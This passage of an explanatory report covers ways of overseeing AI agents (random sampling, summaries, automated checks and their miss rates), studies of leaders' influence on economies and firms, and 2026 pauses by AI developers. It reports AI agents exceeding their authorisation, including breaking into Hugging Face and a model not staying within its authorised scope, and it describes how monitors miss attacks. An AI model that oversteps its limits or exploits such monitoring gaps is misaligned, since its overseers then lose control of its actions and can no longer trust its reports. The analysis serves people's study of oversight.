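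However, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. This suggests that people still set the pace of much of the work, at least in sessions where an employee and an agent take turns. It also gives Anthropic a strong reason to reduce the waiting, because an agent that works for 20% of a session could do up to five times as much if it never had to wait. Anthropic is in much the same position as the boards in Critch's story, which held fewer meetings with their AI chief executives because the meetings slowed the firm down.

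All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agents and chose what to measure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes the newest outside check, in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and a finding about speed doesn't confirm that the monitors catch what they should.

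### Sampling, summaries and automated review

A reviewer with too many actions to read can check a random sample. In the example with 1,000 agents, 960 checks a day would give a fair estimate of how often a common mistake occurs. If one action in a hundred was wrong, the sample would contain about ten of the day's 1,000 mistakes. If one in a thousand was wrong, the reviewer would have a 62% chance of finding at least one mistake. But the reviewer would have less than a 1% chance of seeing any particular action, so sampling would rarely stop a single disastrous action. Sampling actions after they happened would also have been too late to prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

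Summaries can also save time. If each agent's 100 actions became one report, the reviewer of 1,000 agents would again have 29 seconds for each report. They could notice an agent pursuing the wrong goal, which is easy to miss in a list of separate commands. Users reject plans more often than single requests, which is some reason to think reviewers would object when they noticed such a mistake. But they could only object to what the report mentioned. An agent that misunderstood its task might report the work as finished, and if a summary left out a deleted file, anyone relying on it would not know about the deletion.

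Automated review can cover every action and leave people time for the hardest cases. If the system flags 50 cases a week, one person working 40 hours could spend 48 minutes on each. However, that person never sees the cases the system fails to flag. The automated check in the approval study missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and if the checker and the agents run on similar models, they may miss the same things. Thousands of copies of one checker would also repeat the same mistake, whereas careless human reviewers make different ones.

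Each method requires someone to decide which actions to sample, what a summary must include or how suspicious an action has to be before the system blocks it. Anthropic set Claude Code's automatic mode to return to asking for approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Customers can add actions that the check must always refuse, and administrators can turn the mode off, so users keep some control over the rules. But most people leave default settings alone, and a change to the check can affect what agents do in all their sessions at once. Anthropic strengthened the check after the safety company Apollo Research supplied examples of attacks that had got past it, and the share of test attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

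The designers of such a system can have more influence over the agents than the people who review individual cases. A reviewer may overrule an agent in all 50 cases sent for review that week, but the ranking system selects those cases. Anthropic says it will give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data to verify its safety practices. The evaluators could plant dangerous actions among ordinary ones, as in the approval study, and count how many reach a person.

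## Natural experiments on the influence of leaders

The people who review agents' work and those who design the checks usually answer to someone at the top of an organisation. If any individual can influence a large system, it should be that person. Winner doubted that even a leader could, because he thought whoever took over a large organisation would do much the same things to keep it going.

Comparing leaders' records can't show how much influence they had, because good results may be the reason a leader stayed in office. Voters tend to re-elect governments during booms, and boards may dismiss chief executives when profits fall. An ideal experiment would replace leaders at random. Deaths from illness or accidents come close, because their timing has little to do with how the country or firm is doing. The change afterwards roughly measures how much difference it made to have that leader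 rather than the successor. Hospital stays also take leaders away, but the same person usually returns.

### Deaths of national leaders

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) covers 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. It excludes the 28 who were assassinated, since a political or economic crisis may have prompted the killings. Of the rest, who died naturally or in accidents, 57 led countries with enough data on economic growth. These 57 were on average eight years older than other leaders but otherwise broadly similar.

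For each death, they compared average growth in income per head over the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies a lot anyway, so they tested whether it changed more than usual for those countries. Let σ be the standard deviation of a country's growth from year to year, and θ the standard deviation of leaders' contributions to growth. If a successor is no more like the dead leader than anyone else, the change between the two five-year averages has a variance of

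2σ²/5 + 2θ².

The first term is the variance due to luck, and the second is the variance due to changing leaders. Across the 57 deaths, the total variance was 31% higher than luck alone would produce. With σ at six percentage points, θ is about 1.5 points. A leader one standard deviation better than average would therefore raise growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Compounded over five years, that would make income per head nearly 8% higher.

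Growth was about as likely to improve as to worsen after a death. In China, it averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after he died in 1976. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year from his death to the end of the data. Such cases prove little individually, because much else changed at the same time. But when Jones and Olken repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found no unusual change in growth.

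The effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation difference between leaders corresponded to a difference of about 2.1 percentage points in annual growth. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature to oppose them. It was absent in the poorest countries, perhaps because weak governments could not carry out a leader's plans. However, splitting the 57 leaders' deaths into smaller groups leaves few cases in each.

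An earlier draft of *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2004) offers three possible reasons for the result in democracies. Institutions may limit what a leader can do, the successor may come from the same party, or voters' stable preferences may lead any successor to similar policies. If institutions are the reason, a democratic leader could not change the economy's course even if they wanted to. If the successors were similar, the deaths did not put anyone very different in charge. The same can happen in an autocracy. When Chiang Kai-shek died in 1975, his son took over Taiwan and growth hardly changed, but that does not show that Chiang had no influence.

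### How hard it is to credit one leader

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual leaders since 1950 contributed to economic growth. Of about 650 leaders who held office for at least three years, only about 45 had a contribution they could distinguish from zero.

Luck is the main obstacle to measuring how much leaders contribute to economic growth. In Easterly and Pennings's simulations, leaders' contributions have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, while luck in any one year has a standard deviation of five. Over a six-year term, this works out to luck moving average growth by about two points, more than most leaders do. When one leader's average growth was a point higher than another's, the first leader's true contribution was only 0.18 points higher on average. Crediting leaders with all the growth during their terms produced errors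 more than twice as large as assuming that every leader was equally good. The best method Easterly and Pennings found was only slightly more accurate than that assumption.

Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the largest positive contribution to growth that was statistically significant. The most negative was that of General Raoul Cédras, who overthrew Haiti's elected president and brought on foreign sanctions that crippled the economy. Autocrats were no more common among the 45 than other leaders. Easterly and Pennings found that autocrats' contributions varied more, but growth in autocracies is also more erratic, which makes each contribution harder to detect. The list of leaders with significant contributions often changed when they used other growth data.

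Leaders can therefore matter a good deal even though hardly anyone can tell which ones did. This makes it harder to hold them to account, because voters who reward a government for a boom may mostly be rewarding luck.

### Shuffling the order of leaders

Deaths in office are rare, so *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) introduces a test that uses data on every leader. One of its examples is Sun Microsystems, which Joy co-founded. The company's share price fell from $27 to $4 after Jonathan Schwartz became chief executive, but the price alone cannot show how much of the fall he caused.

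Their test measures how closely changes in an outcome, such as growth, match the periods when different leaders were in charge. It then shuffles the order of the leaders within each country, keeping each leader's time in office the same length, and measures again. If leaders matter, the real order should fit better than most of the shuffled ones. The comparison is necessary because any division of history into terms will fit partly by chance. For American mayors, the real terms appeared to explain 60.8% of the variation in local employment, but shuffled terms explained 60.6% on average.

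The real order of national leaders fitted economic growth better than all but three of 1,000 shuffled orders. Berry and Fowler estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, almost exactly what Jones and Olken found. Berry and Fowler also say that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. This seems to be a share of the standard deviation, since 1.5 points is about a quarter of the six-point standard deviation in growth. The share of the variance, the more usual measure, would be only about 6% (0.24 squared).

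The effect was again largest in autocracies, at about two points, though the evidence there was borderline. It was about 1.5 points in countries that had moved between autocracy and democracy, and there was little sign of it in countries that had always been democratic.

This agreement is useful because, as Berry and Fowler point out, studies of deaths have a weakness. A leader's unexpected death can disrupt a government, and the disruption might change growth even if all leaders were equally good. Jones and Olken tried to avoid this problem by also leaving out the first year or two after each death, and the results were generally similar. The shuffling test is much less sensitive to such disruption.

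American governors had no detectable effect on income or employment in their states, but they did affect how much revenue the state raised, how much federal aid it received and its rate of property crime. Governors therefore seem to have more influence over a state's budget than over its economy. Mayors had no detectable effect on any outcome tested, including crime and the number of city employees.

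Berry and Fowler then applied the test to the chief executives of nearly 600 major American companies between 1970 and 2015. They looked at nine outcomes, including investment, debt and return on assets, and found a statistically significant effect only on cash holdings. If no chief executive had any effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one such result 37% of the time (arithmetic). Using the same method, they found clear effects for coaches in all the professional and college sports they studied, so the method can detect leaders' influence when it is large enough.

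### Chief executives in hospital

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, reached a different conclusion by studying Danish firms whose chief executives were in hospital. They matched company records to Denmark's national patient register, which records the length of each hospital stay and the reason for it. In data on 12,753 firms from 1996 to 2012, profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital, but there was no similar effect when other senior managers were.

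*Estimating the Value of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2011), an earlier draft based on 8,798 firms, gives more detail on the size of the effect. The table shows average operating profit as a percentage of firm assets.

| Chief executive's days in hospital that year | Operating profit as a share of assets |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| 1 | 9.6% |
| 5–9 | 8.3% |
| 10–19 | 7.7% |
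| 20 or more | 7.9% |

These averages could mislead if firms with ill chief executives were weaker to begin with. When the draft compared the same firm under the same chief executive in different years, a ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability by 4%, while stays of less than five days had no significant effect. The firm's performance might also have affected how long its chief executive stayed away, so the researchers predicted the length of each absence from the share of patients across Denmark who had long stays for the same condition. Longer absences were still associated with lower profits.

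Berry and Fowler's result need not contradict this, because the two methods compare different things. Suppose a firm earns 10 million kroner a year under any competent chief executive and 8 million with nobody in charge. A study of absences would find that the chief executive was worth 2 million a year. The shuffling test would find no effect, because profits would be the same whoever held the job. Berry and Fowler accept that careful hiring could make chief executives perform alike even if the job is important.

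The firms were also different. Most of the Danish ones were private, and in the draft their average sales were about $25 million a year. The published study found larger effects in growing and family-controlled firms, in industries that rely heavily on skilled staff, and under younger chief executives. Major American companies may have more people able to keep things running. Berry and Fowler also assume that leaders affect results only in the years they serve, so their test could miss the benefit of a factory that one chief executive built but that made money only under the next. The test also doesn't reliably detect small effects.

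Neither method measures a chief executive's full influence. An unplanned absence is a poor guide to what a firm would lose if it had time to prepare, and a comparison of executives who all passed the same selection is weak evidence of how a firm would perform under someone its board would never have hired.

### Deaths of chief executives

When a chief executive dies in office, the firm changes leaders at a time the board did not choose, which allows a more direct comparison between one chief executive and the next. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) covers 449 chief executives of listed American firms who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. After the sudden deaths, share prices fell by an average of about 1% over four days relative to their expected movement, a change that was not statistically significant. But they fell by at least 13% in a tenth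 of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth.

| Sudden deaths | Average share price change over four days |
|---|---|
| Chief executives under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executives over 65 | +4.4% |
| Young founders | −5.9% |
| Old founders | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of firms | −6.7% |
| Largest third of firms | +1.6% |

Some shareholders evidently expected the successor to be worse, and others were glad of the change. Share prices show only what investors expect, and a price can rise because the dead chief executive was overpaid rather than bad at the job. But later results suggest that investors' expectations had some basis. Over the next three years, the third of firms with the worst price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar firms that had not lost a chief executive, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

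Average profitability did not change after sudden deaths, but profitability at individual firms rose or fell by more than usual. Jenter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found no average effect in American public firms because the gains and losses cancelled out. Such cancelling can't explain Berry and Fowler's result, since their test counts gains and losses alike. Firm size is a more likely explanation. Researchers who studied startups in Norway and the United States found that an entrepreneur's death severely damaged the business, while the average price reaction in the largest third of Jenter and colleagues' firms was small.

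The evidence that chief executives matter is fairly strong for small and founder-led firms, but weaker for the largest companies. Constraints on leaders may be part of the reason. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which would make a good founder more valuable and a bad one more damaging. This would fit the evidence on autocrats, whose countries also did much better or worse depending on who was in charge.

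Winner's claim that it hardly matters who is in charge therefore fails for autocracies and many firms. It holds up better for established democracies, at least in terms of growth.

### Beyond one country or firm

All these studies measure a leader's effect on the leader's own country or firm, and their methods would hide much of any wider effect. Jones and Olken remove changes in growth that all countries share in a given year, and Jenter and colleagues compare each firm's profits with those of similar firms. These adjustments keep the effects of a recession from being mistaken for the effects of a leader's death. But if a new chief executive started a price war that lowered profits by two percentage points at the firm and at all its rivals, the comparison would show no effect. The studies therefore can't show whether a leader has directional control over an industry.

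The leaders in these studies also relied on other people to carry out their instructions, and AI agents might do so more faithfully. The agents might also keep the firm running so smoothly that profits would not change if the chief executive spent ten days in hospital. That could mean the chief executive no longer mattered, or that the agents were still following the chief executive's instructions. To find out which, researchers would have to change the instructions and see whether the firm's behaviour changed.

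## AI developers' attempts to slow down in 2026

In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said that AI was advancing too fast and that no single company could slow it down. The record of that year shows what they did while saying this, but it can't prove that they were right, because nobody knows how the industry would have developed if no company had paused. Studies of chief executives can't test the claim either.

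### A dropped pledge and a joint appeal

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

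This condition makes some sense, since a company that is level with its rivals would gain the world little time by stopping. But if every company followed the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would pause, even if all of them thought the industry should.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

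In July, employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. They wrote that the world might need more time as companies came close to automating AI research, but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down together.

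The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Some of the people who complained of competitive pressure could therefore order a pause, or at least argue for one at the top of their companies. They did not claim that stopping was impossible, and signing did not commit anyone to stop.

### OpenAI's pauses

Several incidents in which AI agents exceeded what their developers had authorised, including the one at Hugging Face in July, prompted some of the attempts to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes this as one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

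OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. Monitoring alone increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

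For a few weeks, frontier AI developers all seemed to have slowed down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but added that the AI companies had no formal agreement. Unlike the drivers, then, any of them could try to get ahead, and PYMNTS's headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that at least Meta was trying. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

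OpenAI paused again later that month. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, so customers waited less than two months longer than planned for a newer Astra.

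### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He also feared what more capable agents could do in another incident like the one at Hugging Face. He did not propose that companies stop training models, but he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

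Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to one part of his plan, giving outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access that employees have. This would make Anthropic's conduct easier to check but would not itself slow the company down. The parts of the plan that would limit the speed of development depended on others. Companies in democratic countries would have to agree on limits, in some cases with government help, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

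Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. A company also gives up much less by agreeing that the industry should slow down than by slowing down first.

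ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited his own company's delay of a model. His example shows that Meta had operational control over its own product, but it doesn't address Amodei's concern about the speed of the industry as a whole.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone. This is a good objection to an agreement between the leading developers, because if they can only control AI's direction jointly, agreeing gives them more power over everyone else. Having a government set the limits would partly answer the objection, but only for the people that government represents.

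The US government did not want to impose a slowdown. Donald Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The Chinese newspaper Global Times criticised Amodei's plan. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, quotes the newspaper's view that the plan was an attempt to hold back China's AI development and protect American dominance.

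On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The audits do not limit the speed of AI development, but they could make a later agreement on speed easier to verify.

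### Further steps from October to December

In a prospectus filed on 26 October, ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the wider public in an essay on 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

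Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some, but not all, of the lost time.

He also announced a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety research immediately. The rule covers only the new model, so Anthropic can presumably keep using earlier models for capabilities research during the wait. The waiting period therefore probably delays the next model by less than 14 days.

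Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait much longer, 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he no longer relies on companies to pace development voluntarily, and thinks only legislation can make all of them comply.

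A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal. *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safeguards improve. OpenAI had already published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a step towards a common yardstick. It complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies applied similar standards.

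### How powerless the companies were

The Associated Press points out in *The problem with slowing down AI* (The Times of Israel) that the leading companies could in theory slow their models' progress at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic did so repeatedly in 2026. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. These pauses would refute the claim of powerlessness if it meant that competition prevents a company from pausing at all.

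The companies' more serious claim is that when one company slows down alone, it costs that company too much and changes too little. The evidence on cost is mixed. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost" but gave no figure, and it postponed its stock market listing while it worked on safety. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's first essay. But Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing after telling investors about its delay. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the second essay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day, which may explain much of the rise.

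Another way to judge a pause is to compare its length with the company's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Competition with China is therefore a weak reason to refuse a six-week pause, though it would be a much stronger reason to refuse a year-long one, which no company has tried.

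Most of the pauses were also partial.

| What the company held back | For how long | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release (August) | Two weeks | Astra's release began on 3 September |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | Security tests, then training from 1 October |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra (October) | Shelved | Astra 6.2 was out by late November |
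| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects continued |

Companies calling for restraint kept releasing models throughout, as did their rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November, while it was delaying pretraining. Google had released Gemini Neon by late November, and Mowshowitz found the reaction to it remarkably positive.

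There is no evidence that any of these pauses measurably delayed the industry. New releases don't rule out a delay, because companies had trained many of those models before they paused. If a pretraining run starts in January instead of November, the effect would not appear until 2027. But Amodei's remark about Mythos suggests that holding back a model mainly helped competitors catch up. A shrinking lead hurts the leader and is a sign that its rivals did not slow down with it.

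Even a real effect might be too small to notice. If the efforts of five equal developers add up, as in one version of the earlier example, a complete six-week stop by one of them delays the industry by 1.2 weeks. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so a delay that short would be almost impossible to detect.

Outsiders also have to take much of the record on trust. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risks. Embedded evaluators could check such claims, but Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access they promised. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group,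 reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

Whether better checks would help depends on what the companies want. Martin thinks they see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Suppose, using made-up values, that slowing down together is worth 3 to each of two companies, racing each other is worth 1, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 4, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it won't slow down even if it fully trusts its rival's promise to do so. It would slow down only if a penalty or something else changed the rewards.

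If racing alone is worth only 2, a company that is sure its rival will slow down should slow down too. Let q be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so slowing down is better when

3q > 1 + q, or q > ½.

In this second case, evaluators who make each company's promises more believable could be enough. The leaders' statements in September fit this case better, since the leaders said they wanted to slow down if others did. But a company in the first case would have good reason to say the same thing, hoping its rivals would slow down while it carried on. Amodei's request for a law suggests that he doesn't expect promises and inspections to be enough for everyone.

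One company can also influence others by example. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. OpenAI's promise on evaluators, made within a day of Anthropic's, is the clearest recorded case of one operator changing another's declared policy, though it concerned oversight, which is easier to copy than a delay. Amodei concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate.

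### One resignation and 1,386 signatures

A few days before Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, then echoed the warning. The Associated Press reported that the industry leaders' agreement "came after" the resignation, but this order of events does not show that Coxon caused the agreement.

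The leaders were probably already moving toward a slowdown before the resignation. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and he did not list the resignation among his reasons for changing his mind. OpenAI had slowed its training in August. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. However, these are the leaders' own accounts, and a chief executive has little reason to credit an employee who has just left in protest.

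Coxon may have affected the essay's timing or reception. Alberto argues that the resignation brought worries about AI safety into the mainstream, which prepared the public for Amodei's proposal. Martin gives most weight to the Hugging Face incident and evidence of AI misuse, and mentions scientists' warnings as part of growing concern. Dated drafts of the essay or internal messages from early September might show whether Amodei would have published it anyway. Without them, nobody can say whether Coxon was decisive. Even if he was decisive in producing the essay and a set of promises, nobody has shown that either slowed the industry.

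The influence of the July statement is easier to trace. Amodei named "pacing the frontier" as the goal of his plan and linked those words to the statement's website, so he took at least the name for the idea from the statement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. In the example with two companies, such common knowledge could raise each one's estimate of q.

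A typical signatory had hardly any of this influence. Each signature was 0.07% of the 1,386, and the statement would have had the same influence without it. The people who wrote the statement, and those whose job titles made it newsworthy, probably mattered far more. Its main request was to the US government, and two months later the president refused to slow AI down. In September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but there is no evidence that the statement led to it.

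The signatories did not threaten to stop working. Anthropic says people still supervised all the AI research it measured in August, so a strike by a large part of one company's research staff would probably have slowed that company down. To slow the industry, staff at rival companies would have had to join the strike.
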